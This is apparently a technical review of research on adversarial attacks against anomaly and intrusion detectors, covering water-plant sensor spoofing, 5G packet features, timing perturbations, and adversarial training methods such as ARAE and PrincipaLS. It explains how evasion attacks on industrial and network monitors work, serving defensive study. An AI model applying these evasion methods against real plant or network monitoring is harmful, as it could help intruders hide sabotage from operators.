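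Kravchik and Shabtai took 18 SWaT attacks that used false sensor readings and tried to disguise them with a gradient search, assuming the intruder knew the detector completely. In one of these attacks, a water-level sensor reports too high a level and the tank underflows. Against a convolutional network that monitored only this sensor, the search kept the reported level high without raising an alarm. When they added one more feature to the model, the search removed the alarm by bringing the reported level back to the value the model predicted, and the tank would no longer have underflowed. Autoencoders behaved the same way. When they limited the size of the changes, for example to 0.05, the search failed in every experiment.

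This makes physical sense. Almost any smooth curve is plausible for a single level sensor considered alone. When the detector also receives a related measurement, a false level has to be consistent with it, and the easiest way to restore consistency is often to report the true level.

But the experiment is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The published search reduces the detector's error until it falls below the threshold, and no separate term rewards keeping the tank level wrong. A search that held the false level fixed and adjusted the other feature to match might have succeeded, and the threat model allows the intruder to change several sensors. Kravchik and Shabtai show individual examples instead of a success rate over the 18 attacks. They also worked from recorded data, so they had to infer the physical effect from the readings, and they acknowledge that a real plant might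 respond differently.

The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because their intruders control different things. Kravchik and Shabtai consider Erba and colleagues' intruder unrealistically powerful, but the Stuxnet malware had this kind of power. It sabotaged Iranian centrifuges while sending normal-looking readings to the monitoring system. A plant that authenticated its sensor signals all the way to the detector could force an intruder into the harder position that Kravchik and Shabtai studied. Erba and colleagues note that authentication would eventually prevent their attack, though it would place some burden on normal operations.

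### From numbers back to packets

Most network detectors examine features computed from packets, such as sizes, flags and the time between packets, rather than the packets themselves. A gradient attack changes these features, and the attacker then has to find traffic that produces the new values. *SAGE-5GC* (Manca, Scano and colleagues, 2026), a set of guidelines for testing detectors in the core of 5G mobile networks, separates two requirements. Let F(p) be the feature vector of a packet p. A changed vector x′ is feasible if some packet p′ satisfies F(p′) = x′. The packet p′ is compliant if it also obeys the protocol and still carries out the attack.

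Suppose a detector uses the average and maximum size of four packets, which are 600 and 900 bytes. An attack on the features might bring the reconstruction error below the threshold by lowering the maximum to 500 and leaving the average unchanged. This change is infeasible because no four packets can have an average size greater than their maximum.

A feasible change can still destroy the attack. One of the attacks in Manca and colleagues' data sends a forged request to delete a user's session. Changing the message type to a routine heartbeat would make the packet look more normal and keep it valid, but the packet would no longer delete the session. Larger perturbation budgets make this worse. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn any malicious input into an exact copy of a normal one, so the evasion rate reaches 100% even though none of the inputs is still an attack. When a paper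 reports more evasion at larger budgets, some of the counted successes may therefore be harmless inputs.

Manca and colleagues dealt with this by choosing in advance which packet fields the attacker could change. Their attacker sees the detector's scores, knows how it computes the features and may try up to 100 variants of each packet. They tested 12 standard detectors and four ensembles that combine several of them. On unaltered traffic, every ensemble had an F1 of at least 0.997, yet the attack evaded each of them at least 98.4% of the time when the features were unscaled. Random changes to the same fields, with one try per packet, never evaded 14 of the 16 detectors. The attacker's success therefore depended heavily on seeing the scores. It also depended on preprocessing, since rescaling the features reduced the evasion rate against a nearest-neighbour detector from 100% to zero.

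None of the 16 detectors was an autoencoder. The closest was PCA, which also scores inputs by reconstruction error, and the attack never evaded it. But PCA's threshold was unusably low, raising false alarms on 31% of normal packets, and a low threshold is harder for an attacker to get below. These results also don't measure transfer, since the attacker queried each detector directly. Manca and colleagues did not turn the altered features back into traffic that a network could replay.

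### Changing only the timing of packets

PANDA, a framework that Swain and colleagues published in 2024, tries to solve the problem of converting altered data back into packets. It represents each packet as a row of 235 bits that encode its length, its addresses and ports, and the time since the previous packet. A sequence of 235 packets forms a square black-and-white image. This conversion is reversible, so an attacker can alter the image with computer vision methods and, in principle, turn it back into traffic. PANDA changes only the 32 timing bits in each row and leaves the packets' contents unchanged.

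This restriction suits some attacks better than others. Scanning a computer for open ports works at almost any speed, but a flood of requests fails if they arrive too slowly. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bunzel and Siwakoti, 2026) follows PANDA in focusing on port scans, searches for running services and ARP spoofing, in which one computer impersonates another on the local network.

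PANDA is a transfer attack that applies a version of FGSM to a surrogate, a convolutional autoencoder trained on normal traffic. According to Bunzel and Siwakoti, the altered traffic transfers to other intrusion detectors, but they give no transfer rates. In their own experiments, they attack the surrogate itself, whose threshold is the 95th percentile of its errors on normal training data.

When they saved the altered traffic as a standard packet file and read it back, the reconstruction error returned almost to its value before the disguise, so the evasion largely disappeared. They attribute this to the file format, which stores times in whole microseconds, and to the need for each timestamp to be later than the last. The perturbation budget of ε = 0.5 probably contributed too. The pixels represent bits, so a step can leave a pixel halfway between 0 and 1, a value that a packet cannot store.

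Bunzel and Siwakoti also built two additional detectors to catch PANDA's alterations. The Residual Localisation Detector (RLD) measures what share of the reconstruction error lies in the timing columns:

S = (error in the timing columns) / (error in all columns)

It raises an alarm when S reaches 0.160. The other detector, Feature-Space Perturbation Consistency (FPC), is a small autoencoder that takes only the timing bits as input and raises an alarm when it reconstructs them badly.

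| | RLD | FPC |
|---|---|---|
| Altered sequences tested | 39,058 | 1,342 |
| Missed | 111 | 19 |
| TPR | 0.9972 | 0.986 |
| False alarms on the same number of clean sequences | 2 | 1 |

The averages hide some very poor results. On traffic involving a Lenovo smart bulb, RLD caught only 28% of altered port scans and 24% of altered service searches. RLD missed only 111 of the 39,058 sequences in total, so these two cases can include at most about 150 sequences and barely affect the overall TPR.

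A larger gap in the evidence is that Bunzel and Siwakoti tested neither RLD nor FPC on traffic that could both cross a network and evade the original detector. They tested RLD on the arrays in memory, which evade the original detector but aren't yet packets. They tested FPC on traffic they had saved and read back, which consists of real packets but has lost most of its disguise, so the original detector would probably have caught much of it anyway. The false-alarm figures are also hard to interpret, because the clean sequences appear to include unaltered attacks as well as ordinary traffic.

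It isn't entirely clear that the altered inputs were good disguises. The attack is supposed to lower the reconstruction error, but the printed formula adds the gradient step, which would raise it. The description of how ε was chosen also has the error rising up to 0.5. This may be a mistake in the write-up, but if the experiments used the printed sign, the altered inputs were easier for the additional detectors to catch than real evasion attempts would be.

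Bunzel and Siwakoti did not run an adaptive attack. Their attacker doesn't know that RLD and FPC exist, and both detectors check exactly where PANDA makes its changes. Bunzel and Siwakoti acknowledge that an attacker could alter other packet fields instead or optimise directly against the new detectors. Near-perfect results against one known attack are little evidence of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who knew how they worked.

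### Measured transfer rates

*FEVA-ICS* (Ghosh, Meshram and colleagues, 2026) reports transfer rates for detectors trained on SWaT and BATADAL. It compares FGSM, computed on a surrogate network, with its own query attack, CorrShift. CorrShift shifts correlated sensors together by up to 1% of each sensor's range, and uses the detector's outputs to choose among the possible shifts.

Both attacks follow restrictions that suit a physical plant. Sensor readings have to stay within their valid ranges, and the attacker can't change on/off equipment such as pumps. Changes also have to be smooth over time, because a sudden jump in temperature would attract attention by itself. When a detector examines overlapping stretches of data, the attacker has to alter a reading the same way in every stretch that contains it.

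These rules still don't guarantee that the readings are physically possible, because Ghosh and colleagues use correlations between sensors instead of modeling the plant's physics. If an attacker raises a tank's reported inflow and level by 1% each for an hour, the two readings move in the same direction, as the correlation suggests they should. But extra inflow would make the level climb steadily through the hour, not raise it by a constant 1%.

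They tested transfer between four pairs of detectors, and in each case built the examples against one detector and then tried them on the other:

| Attack built for | Tried on | Data | FGSM | CorrShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural network | Random forest | SWaT | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Decision tree | Convolutional network | SWaT | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Nearest neighbours | Decision tree | BATADAL | 0.67 | 0.74 |
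| Decision tree | Nearest neighbours | BATADAL | 0.90 | 0.96 |

These rates appear to count every wrong answer, including false alarms on normal data, so we can't read them as the share of attacks that escaped detection. The FGSM budget was 0.1 for normal samples but only 0.001 for attack samples, which made false alarms much easier to cause. When Ghosh and colleagues attacked the random forest with FGSM through a surrogate, its recall fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Its accuracy and precision imply that its false positive rate rose from about 1% to 59%, so most of the damage was false alarms.

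The rate of 0.12 may instead understate the attack's success. Ghosh and colleagues interpret it as a failure to transfer, because the decision tree takes stretches of time as input and the convolutional network takes single moments. But the exact figure, 0.1214, is also the share of attack samples in their SWaT data, and a detector that missed every attack and raised no false alarms would have the same error rate. The match could be a coincidence, but if it isn't, the lowest transfer rate in the table represents complete evasion.

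No pair includes an autoencoder, although Ghosh and colleagues attacked one directly. CorrShift reduced the recall of an LSTM autoencoder on SWaT from 0.80 to 0.0001. The detector's accuracy fell to zero, so it also raised alarms on essentially all the normal data. It was already a poor detector, with a threshold at the 80th percentile of errors and results on clean data that imply an FPR of about 18%. The attack succeeded even though such a low threshold should make evasion harder.

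This is difficult to reconcile with Kravchik and Shabtai's finding that small changes never hid an attack. A shift of about 1% barely changes a badly falsified water level, so the attack should still do its intended damage. Ghosh and colleagues included a convolutional network based on Kravchik and Shabtai's work, and CorrShift reduced its recall from 0.99 to zero. That network may not be a faithful copy, since Kravchik and Shabtai reported a recall of only 0.79 for theirs on SWaT. The attack methods also differ, as CorrShift selects its shifts by counting wrong answers, whereas Kravchik and Shabtai followed gradients. Still, the CorrShift result makes it risky to assume that physical constraints alone will protect a detector.

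CorrShift must query the detector many times, which Erba and colleagues considered too risky on a live plant. An attacker with a good enough copy of the detector could query the copy instead. The transfer rates suggest that this might work between some kinds of detector, but for autoencoders on water data, the better evidence comes from Erba and colleagues' separately trained network, which needed no queries.

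Two of the 14 detectors that Ghosh and colleagues tested had undergone adversarial training. One was a naive Bayes classifier, and CorrShift still reduced its recall to zero. The other was a decision tree on BATADAL that kept a recall of 0.37 under attack, while an ordinary decision tree's recall on the same data fell to zero. That is some improvement, but both trees had an FPR of around 30% even before the attack. Both adversarially trained models were also classifiers trained on labelled attacks, unlike an autoencoder.

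## ARAE, an autoencoder trained on perturbed normal images

A developer can train an autoencoder adversarially without any anomalies. In *ARAE*, Salehi, Arya and colleagues (2020) attacked normal images during training and taught the network to reconstruct the unaltered originals. They mainly wanted to detect ordinary anomalies better, and tested resistance to attack only briefly. Other researchers have since used the ARAE loss on sensor data from a water network.

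### Anomalies that reconstruct too well

Salehi and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained only on normal images often generalises well enough to reconstruct anomalies too. The journal version of *ARAE* (2021) attributes this to the network learning low-level, generic features. For example, a network trained on pictures of the digit 8 may learn to draw short curved strokes, which can also form a 3.

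ARAE relies on the idea that networks trained to resist attacks tend to learn more meaningful features. If tiny pixel changes can alter a feature drastically, the feature probably reveals little about what the picture shows. A network that drops such features should keep the ones that matter for normal images and have fewer features for reconstructing an anomaly.

The attack therefore targets the code. For each normal image x, it looks for the small change δ that moves the code furthest:

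max over δ with ||δ||∞ ≤ ε of ||Enc(x + δ) − Enc(x)||

Enc is the encoder, and x* is the altered image x + δ. The attack uses neither the decoder nor the reconstruction error. It has to start from a small random perturbation of x, because at x itself the distance between the codes is zero and has no useful gradient.

Training then adjusts the network to reduce the sum of two terms:

||x − Dec(Enc(x*))||² + γ × ||Enc(x*) − Enc(x)||²

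The first term compares the reconstruction of the perturbed image with the clean image. The second, a latent-consistency term, penalises differences between the two images' codes. Salehi and colleagues set γ to 0.1 and used budgets ε of 0.05 and 0.2. They perturbed every training image, so the network is trained to reconstruct only from perturbed inputs, with the clean images as targets.

### One training step on a mixed batch

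Perturbing every input is only one option. A more general training step goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of normal inputs.
2. Pick some of them and attack each one, using the network's current weights.
3. Compute the clean loss on the unaltered inputs and the adversarial loss on the altered ones.
4. Combine the two losses into one number.
5. Adjust the network's weights once to reduce that number, then throw the altered inputs away.

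The next batch needs new attacks, because a perturbation that worked against the old weights may do little against the new ones. The combined loss is

(1 − a) × clean loss + a × adversarial loss

where a is between 0 and 1. Suppose the clean loss is 0.02 and the adversarial loss is 0.10. With a = 0, the total is 0.02, and this is ordinary training with no attack. With a = 0.5, both losses count equally and the total is 0.06. With a = 1, only the altered inputs count and the total is 0.10. ARAE uses a = 1 and adds the latent-consistency term.

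Most experience with choosing the weight *a* comes from classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.5 in all their experiments. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) also weights the two losses equally, and reports better performance than from training on altered inputs alone, partly because clean inputs help preserve accuracy on clean data.

The value of a is separate from the fraction of inputs that the developer perturbs. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, used batches of 32 images and replaced 16 with attacked versions, but gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one. The attacked half therefore contributes 4.8 of a total weight of 20.8, which corresponds to an a of about 0.23.

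Kurakin and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, also show why the choice of attack matters. Training with a one-step attack lowered accuracy on clean images only from 78.4% to 77.6%, and raised accuracy under a one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at the largest budget. But a multi-step version of the attack with the same budget cut the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%. Training on multi-step attacks gave them no benefit, although Mądry and colleagues later made it work on smaller images. Kurakin and colleagues also found that a network trained with one fixed budget ε became robust only to that budget, so they drew a random budget for each example.

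### What the attacks cost

Each step of a PGD attack needs one forward pass to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Updating the weights needs one more of each. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore estimates that a batch with T attack steps takes T + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, or 11 times for a ten-step attack. *Fast is better than free* (2020) rounds this to T times. Training may also need more passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' seven-step training of a large classifier took about four days on one graphics card, according to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019).

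ARAE's attack takes less computation than this because it needs only the encoder. If the encoder and decoder are the same size, ten attack steps take about as much computation as five passes through the whole network. Including the update and one extra encoding of the clean image, a batch takes roughly 6.5 times the usual computation instead of 11 times.

*Adversarial Training for Free!* uses the same backward pass to compute the gradients for the weights and the input, which adds almost no computation. The method trains on each batch m times in a row, altering the inputs a little more each time, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total work about the same. ARAE can't use this method directly because its attack and its weight update follow gradients of different quantities. A developer would have to replace the attack on the latent code with one that increases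 the training loss.

Another way to save time is to attack fewer inputs. With ten attack steps, attacking a quarter of each batch takes about 3.5 times the computation of ordinary training, compared with 11 times for attacking the whole batch. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, tried this on classifiers. On CIFAR-10, attacking only the images closest to a decision boundary during training gave 40.25% accuracy under attack, compared with 38.02% when they attacked every image. Training took 199 minutes instead of 256. This 22% saving is much smaller than the reduction in passes would predict, and smaller than the nearly twofold speed-up they describe.

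It isn't obvious how to apply this to an autoencoder, which has no boundary between classes. One guess is to attack the normal inputs whose errors are already closest to the threshold. Choosing inputs at random can be done with any model, but it reduced accuracy under attack to 30.23% for Ye and colleagues.

Whatever the developer chooses, ARAE adds computation only during training, so the finished detector runs at its usual speed. APAE's search, by contrast, cut the number of images processed per second by 78% when Lo and colleagues timed it.

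### Rebuilding the clean input or the altered one

The choice of target in the adversarial loss matters more than the value of a. ARAE compares the reconstruction of x* with the clean x, so the network learns to remove the perturbation. Comparing it with x* instead would train the network to reproduce altered inputs. The clean input isn't available at test time, so the score is ||x* − AE(x*)|| with either target.

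In the example of the tank with two gauges, the alarm threshold is 0.10. A normal pair of readings is (0.50, 0.50), and an attack with ε = 0.10 changes it to (0.60, 0.40). If training with the clean target succeeds completely, the network returns (0.50, 0.50). The differences are 0.10 and −0.10, so the score is √0.02, or about 0.141, which is above the threshold, and the alarm sounds. If training with the altered target succeeds completely, the network returns (0.60, 0.40), so the score is zero and the alarm does not sound.

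Raising no alarm is correct here, since the original reading was normal. But an intruder who started with the anomalous pair (0.70, 0.30) could use the same budget to reach the same point, (0.60, 0.40). The detector receives identical numbers in both cases, so it has to give them the same score.

| Reconstruction of (0.60, 0.40) | Score | If the original was normal | If the original was anomalous |
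|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.50) | 0.141 | False alarm | Caught |
| (0.55, 0.45) | 0.071 | Correct silence | Missed |
| (0.60, 0.40) | 0 | Correct silence | Missed |

The clean target therefore helps against evasion attacks but makes false-alarm attacks easier, and the altered target does the opposite. No training method can avoid this trade-off when an attacker could produce the same input from either a normal input or an anomaly within the perturbation budget. The clean target is the better choice for a developer who is mainly concerned about disguised anomalies.

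The clean target's effect on the score follows from the triangle inequality:

||x* − AE(x*)|| ≥ ||x* − x|| − ||x − AE(x*)||

Training with the clean image as the target makes the last part small. As it approaches zero, the score approaches the size of the perturbation, which can be large for images. A 28 by 28 digit image has 784 pixels, so an attack that moves every pixel by 0.2 gives a normal image a score of 0.2 × √784, or 5.6, even when the network restores it perfectly. With ε = 0.05, the score is 1.4.

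Denoising autoencoders used the clean target long before ARAE. They receive inputs with random noise and have to return the originals. *Representation Learning* (2012) explains that copying the input no longer works, so the network has to learn where the data lie. In a high-dimensional space, random noise points almost entirely away from the surface on which the data lie, so removing it moves the input back towards that surface. This resembles the projection that APAE computes by searching. ARAE replaces the random noise with the perturbation that changes the code most.

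Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call the clean target a "pull" and add a "push" away from the altered input:

push = max(0, α × ||x* − x|| − ||x* − AE(x*)||)

The push penalises the network whenever the score of the altered input is less than α times the size of the perturbation. In the tank, with α = 1 and a reconstruction of (0.55, 0.45), the pull is 0.071 and the push is 0.141 − 0.071, which is also 0.071. By the triangle inequality above, the push can never exceed the pull when α is at most 1. It mostly trains the network in the same direction as the pull, and it becomes zero once the network restores the clean input exactly. Yamaç and colleagues also keep an ordinary reconstruction loss on clean inputs. Their guarantee covers only the perturbations that occur during training, so the network may still reconstruct other anomalies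 well. The push also explicitly trains the network to give slightly altered normal data a high score, which suits some plants better than others.

Lo and colleagues chose the altered target, so their training reduces the same error that their attack raises. They argue that training should use the same score as the detector, and that a stronger attack in training gives a stronger defence. This makes sense for false-alarm attacks, but evasion attacks lower the error, so training the autoencoder to reduce it does not prepare the detector for them.

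### What the latent-consistency term adds

The second term of ARAE's loss requires x and x* to have nearly the same code. This is compatible only with the clean target, because the decoder returns the same output for inputs with the same code and so can't reproduce x and x* separately.

A stable code also limits how much the output can change. Suppose the decoder stretches distances between codes by at most a factor D. Then

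|err(x*) − err(x)| ≤ ||x* − x|| + D × ||Enc(x*) − Enc(x)||

If a perturbation has length 0.10, the code moves by 0.02 and D = 3, the error changes by at most 0.16. If the code moved by 0.20 instead, the limit would be 0.70. ARAE trains only on perturbed normal images, so a small perturbation may still move the code of an anomaly a long way.

The latent-consistency loss can fall without making the detector more stable. If the encoder divides all its codes by ten and the decoder multiplies them by ten, every reconstruction stays the same, but the squared distance between codes falls by a factor of 100. The factor D rises tenfold, so the limit on the error doesn't improve. Neither term of the loss fixes the scale of the codes. Unless something else does, such as a penalty on large weights, a low latent-consistency loss is poor evidence of a stable detector.

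The tank example also shows a problem with attacking the code. The encoder averages the two gauges, so (0.50, 0.50) has the code 0.50. Changing the pair to (0.60, 0.40) leaves the code at 0.50, whereas changing it to (0.60, 0.60) moves the code to 0.60. ARAE's attack would therefore produce (0.60, 0.60), which is a normal reading, and never (0.60, 0.40), where the gauges disagree. Training would then teach the network to return (0.50, 0.50) when given (0.60, 0.60), which it should reproduce unchanged. If the network output the midpoint, (0.55, 0.55), the normal reading would get an error of 0.071 instead of zero. Mixing in clean inputs, with a below 1, would counteract this because the network would also have to reconstruct (0.60, 0.60) as itself.

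Many real encoders respond strongly to pixel changes that have nothing to do with the data. Salehi and colleagues want to remove these responses. But Lo and colleagues' measurements suggest that attacks on the code are weak on images too. They attacked an ordinary autoencoder trained on handwritten digits, whose AUROC was 0.964 on clean data. Attacking the code lowered it to 0.773. Their formula for this attack leaves anomalies almost unchanged, so it should be compared with an attack that raises the reconstruction error of normal images only. That attack lowered the AUROC to 0.167. A network can become very good at resisting the weaker attack without becoming much better at resisting the stronger one.

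Bouman and Heskes doubt that ARAE's training produces a reliable detector, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data. They did not test ARAE, but base this doubt on their experiments with other autoencoders, which could reconstruct a blend of two digits almost perfectly. Keeping the codes of normal images stable does not prevent an autoencoder from reconstructing such blends well.

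### Clean accuracy and robustness

The journal version reports that ARAE outperformed or was competitive with the best earlier methods on four benchmark datasets and two medical ones, despite a much simpler architecture. Such comparisons reflect differences between the networks as well as the training method. Lo and colleagues removed much of the difference between networks by giving seven detectors the same encoder and decoder design. They made each class of a dataset the normal class in turn, filled half of the test set with images from the other classes, and averaged the AUROCs. The table compares ARAE with an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which encodes each image as a range of likely codes instead of a single one. Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothing. The attack is PGD, applied to both normal images and anomalies.

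| Dataset | Test images | Ordinary autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | ARAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clean | 0.964 | 0.979 | 0.965 |
| | Attacked | 0.051 | 0.087 | 0.133 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Clean | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.901 |
| | Attacked | 0.088 | 0.223 | 0.262 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.578 |
| | Attacked | 0.034 | 0.073 | 0.087 |

On clean images, ARAE improved on the ordinary autoencoder by 0.001, 0.009 and 0.028. Its score of 0.578 on CIFAR-10 was the best clean result of the seven detectors there, but it is not far above guessing. On the other two datasets, the variational autoencoder did better without adversarial training. Lo and colleagues' shared design may suit ARAE less well than its original network did, so these figures could understate its performance. They still give little reason to think that ARAE's training greatly improves the detection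 of undisguised anomalies.

Under attack, ARAE did better than both of the others on every dataset, but it was still much worse than guessing.

Salehi and colleagues' own robustness test could not have revealed this. They used one class, the digit 8, and attacked only the normal test images, which measures resistance only to false-alarm attacks. Lo and colleagues found that adversarial training on normal data alone can leave a detector more vulnerable to evasion attacks than it would be with no defence.

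## Image novelty detectors attacked in both directions

Lo and colleagues attacked normal images and anomalies in the same test and measured how much adversarial training on normal images helped. On handwritten digits, it raised AUROC under attack from 0.051 to 0.357. The gain came from the normal images, because the attack could no longer raise their errors as far, but disguised anomalies became harder to catch. The results first appeared in August 2021, in a paper that also proposed a defence called PrincipaLS, and the journal version followed in April 2023.

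### One loss for both attacks

The task is novelty detection: the training images all come from one class, such as the digit 8, and an image of anything else counts as an anomaly. The attack maximises a loss in which the label y sets the direction:

L(x, y) = y × ||x − AE(x)||

With y = 1 for normal images and −1 for anomalies, each PGD step raises the error of a normal image and lowers that of an anomaly. In the tank example with a step size of 0.05, one step moves the normal pair (0.52, 0.50) to (0.57, 0.45) and raises its error from 0.014 to 0.085.

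Few real attackers could alter both anomalous and normal inputs. An intruder who wants to hide something controls the anomalies but may be unable to alter normal inputs. Someone who instead wants operators to stop trusting the alarm has a reason to attack normal inputs too.

The same loss works for any anomaly score, not just reconstruction error. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* applies it to five recent detectors of product defects. On photographs of toothbrushes, their AUROCs ranged from 0.853 to 1 without an attack, and all five fell to zero under an attack that changed each pixel by at most 2/255.

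### The benchmark and its results

Lo and colleagues used eight attacks. Five are white-box: FGSM, PGD, PGD with momentum, an attack that multiplies pixel values instead of adding to them, and one that changes only a one-pixel-wide frame around the image. The other three are a transfer attack and two adaptive attacks on PrincipaLS. The iterative attacks ran for five steps each.

The five datasets are the MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, MVTec-AD (photographs of industrial products, some with defects) and ShanghaiTech (video frames from 13 scenes). Lo and colleagues shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels, which probably erased many small defects in MVTec-AD. The seven detectors, which all use the same encoder and decoder design, are a plain autoencoder, a variational autoencoder, ARAE and four others that add a competing network or a puzzle-solving task.

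Most of the defences come from image classification. PGD training perturbs the normal training images and teaches the network to reproduce the altered versions. Three variants build on this. Feature denoising puts filters inside the network, smooth training replaces the ReLU units with smoother ones, and rotation training also teaches the network to predict how far an image has been rotated. SOAP instead cleans up each input at test time. The table gives the plain autoencoder's AUROC on clean images, then under PGD attack.

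| Defence | Digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MVTec-AD | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget ε | 25/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 | 2/255 | 8/255 |
| None | 0.964 / 0.051 | 0.892 / 0.088 | 0.550 / 0.034 | 0.667 / 0.032 | 0.523 / 0.034 |
| PGD training | 0.961 / 0.357 | 0.890 / 0.368 | 0.546 / 0.145 | 0.655 / 0.053 | 0.527 / 0.168 |
| Feature denoising | 0.963 / 0.366 | 0.886 / 0.379 | 0.546 / 0.147 | 0.658 / 0.061 | 0.528 / 0.189 |
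| Smooth training | 0.947 / 0.295 | 0.878 / 0.306 | 0.537 / 0.141 | 0.636 / 0.029 | 0.529 / 0.110 |
| Rotation training | 0.967 / 0.333 | 0.891 / 0.375 | 0.547 / 0.139 | 0.677 / 0.050 | 0.516 / 0.163 |
| SOAP | 0.940 / 0.504 | 0.876 / 0.475 | 0.546 / 0.131 | 0.540 / 0.092 | 0.432 / 0.002 |
| APAE | 0.925 / 0.104 | 0.861 / 0.174 | 0.552 / 0.097 | 0.621 / 0.058 | 0.510 / 0.048 |
| PrincipaLS | 0.973 / 0.706 | 0.909 / 0.613 | 0.577 / 0.246 | 0.638 / 0.243 | 0.498 / 0.223 |

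PGD training barely lowers AUROC on clean images and raises it under attack, but never back to 0.5, the level of guessing. The variants add little or do worse. PrincipaLS does clearly better under attack, although on the three harder datasets its AUROC there too stays below 0.25, and on two of them its clean AUROC is lower than with no defence.

Even a detector that scores 0.706 is far from usable. To catch 95% of the attacked anomalous digits, PrincipaLS must also flag 80% of the attacked normal ones, and the PGD-trained autoencoder must flag 91%. Without an attack, they flag 17% and 23% of the normal digits. In practice, an operator couldn't set the thresholds for attacked data, because that requires a sample of attacked anomalies.

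The frame attack changes only 124 of the 1,024 pixels but can change each by a large amount, up to 160/255 on the digits, much as an intruder might completely control a few sensors. PGD training, which uses small changes to every pixel, raised AUROC under this attack only from 0.014 to 0.155 on the digits and left it at zero on ShanghaiTech. PrincipaLS reached 0.636 on the digits but only 0.051 on ShanghaiTech.

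For the transfer attack, Lo and colleagues computed the perturbations on GPND, one of the other detectors, trained on clean images only. These are the AUROCs of the plain autoencoder when they used the results against it:

| Defence | Digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | MVTec-AD | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.790 | 0.562 | 0.227 | 0.595 | 0.220 |
| PGD training | 0.691 | 0.540 | 0.223 | 0.569 | 0.221 |
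| SOAP | 0.863 | 0.611 | 0.231 | 0.582 | 0.202 |
| APAE | 0.730 | 0.513 | 0.255 | 0.553 | 0.207 |
| PrincipaLS | 0.866 | 0.711 | 0.333 | 0.542 | 0.308 |

The three variants of PGD training stay within 0.05 of it throughout. So adversarial training made the detector slightly worse against transfer attacks on four datasets and made no real difference on the fifth. PrincipaLS also scored higher when trained only on clean images, with 0.907 on the digits and 0.742 on Fashion-MNIST, than the adversarially trained version in the table. Lo and colleagues point out that classifiers show this pattern too. These results give a developer who can keep the network's weights secret, and so expects mainly transfer attacks, little reason to train adversarially.

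### Practice against false alarms only

Because every training image is normal (y = 1), the network is trained only against attacks that cause false alarms, never on altered images whose reconstruction error should stay high. Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection*, likewise attribute such detectors' weakness against attacked anomalies to the lack of anomalies in training.

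In Lo and colleagues' histograms of reconstruction errors for the digit 0, clean normal images have lower errors than clean anomalous ones. Under attack, the plain autoencoder gives normal images higher errors than anomalous ones. PGD training brings the normal images' errors back down, but they still overlap with those of the attacked anomalies.

Attacking one group at a time separates the two effects:

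| Dataset | Defence | Both attacked | Only normal images attacked | Only anomalies attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | None | 0.051 | 0.167 | 0.939 |
| | PGD training | 0.357 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| | PrincipaLS | 0.706 | 0.905 | 0.881 |
| Fashion-MNIST | None | 0.088 | 0.284 | 0.788 |
| | PGD training | 0.368 | 0.656 | 0.677 |
| | PrincipaLS | 0.613 | 0.786 | 0.781 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0.034 | 0.111 | 0.332 |
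| | PGD training | 0.145 | 0.309 | 0.328 |
| | PrincipaLS | 0.246 | 0.399 | 0.407 |

The last column shows the effect of evasion. On the digits, the evasion attack lowers the undefended autoencoder's AUROC by only 0.025, but by 0.208 after PGD training. PGD training also doubles the drop on Fashion-MNIST, from 0.104 to 0.213, and leaves it unchanged on CIFAR-10. Against evasion, even PrincipaLS does worse than no defence on the digits and about the same on Fashion-MNIST. It helps only on CIFAR-10, where none of these detectors performs well.

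The undefended autoencoder fails under false-alarm attacks but is barely affected by evasion attacks. A plausible reason is that reconstruction error is easier to raise than to lower, because any mismatch between input and output raises it, while lowering it requires making the output match the input more closely, which far fewer changes to the input do.

PGD training seems to widen that target. Lo and colleagues say that the trained networks overfit to attacked normal images. Training the networks to reproduce altered images, perturbation included, probably contributes, because it lets the attacker steer their output more precisely. The effect hardly shows on clean anomalies, so the clean AUROC does not reveal it.

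AUROC under the two-sided attack can therefore rise while evasion works as well as ever. Take four normal inputs and four anomalies, and a threshold of 0.10 that the operator set on clean data. Suppose training lowers the errors of the attacked normal inputs and does nothing else:

| | Errors of attacked normal inputs | Errors of attacked anomalies | AUROC | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
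| Before training | 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.45 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.20 | 0 | 3 of 4 |
| After training | 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.12 | 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.20 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |

Of the 16 possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, the anomaly has the higher error in none before training and in 12 afterwards, so AUROC rises from 0 to 0.75. False alarms fall from four to one, but the detector still misses the same three anomalies. If training also lowered the remaining anomaly's error from 0.20 to 0.095, the detector would miss all four, and AUROC would still be 0.69.

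### Objections to ARAE and APAE

Lo and colleagues criticize ARAE for its one-sided robustness test, its weak training attack on the latent code, and a loss that compares the reconstruction with the clean image, which a detector in use doesn't have. The distance to the clean image can differ greatly from the real score. When they attacked that distance, the PGD-trained autoencoder kept an AUROC of 0.863 on the digits, compared with 0.357 when they attacked the score itself.

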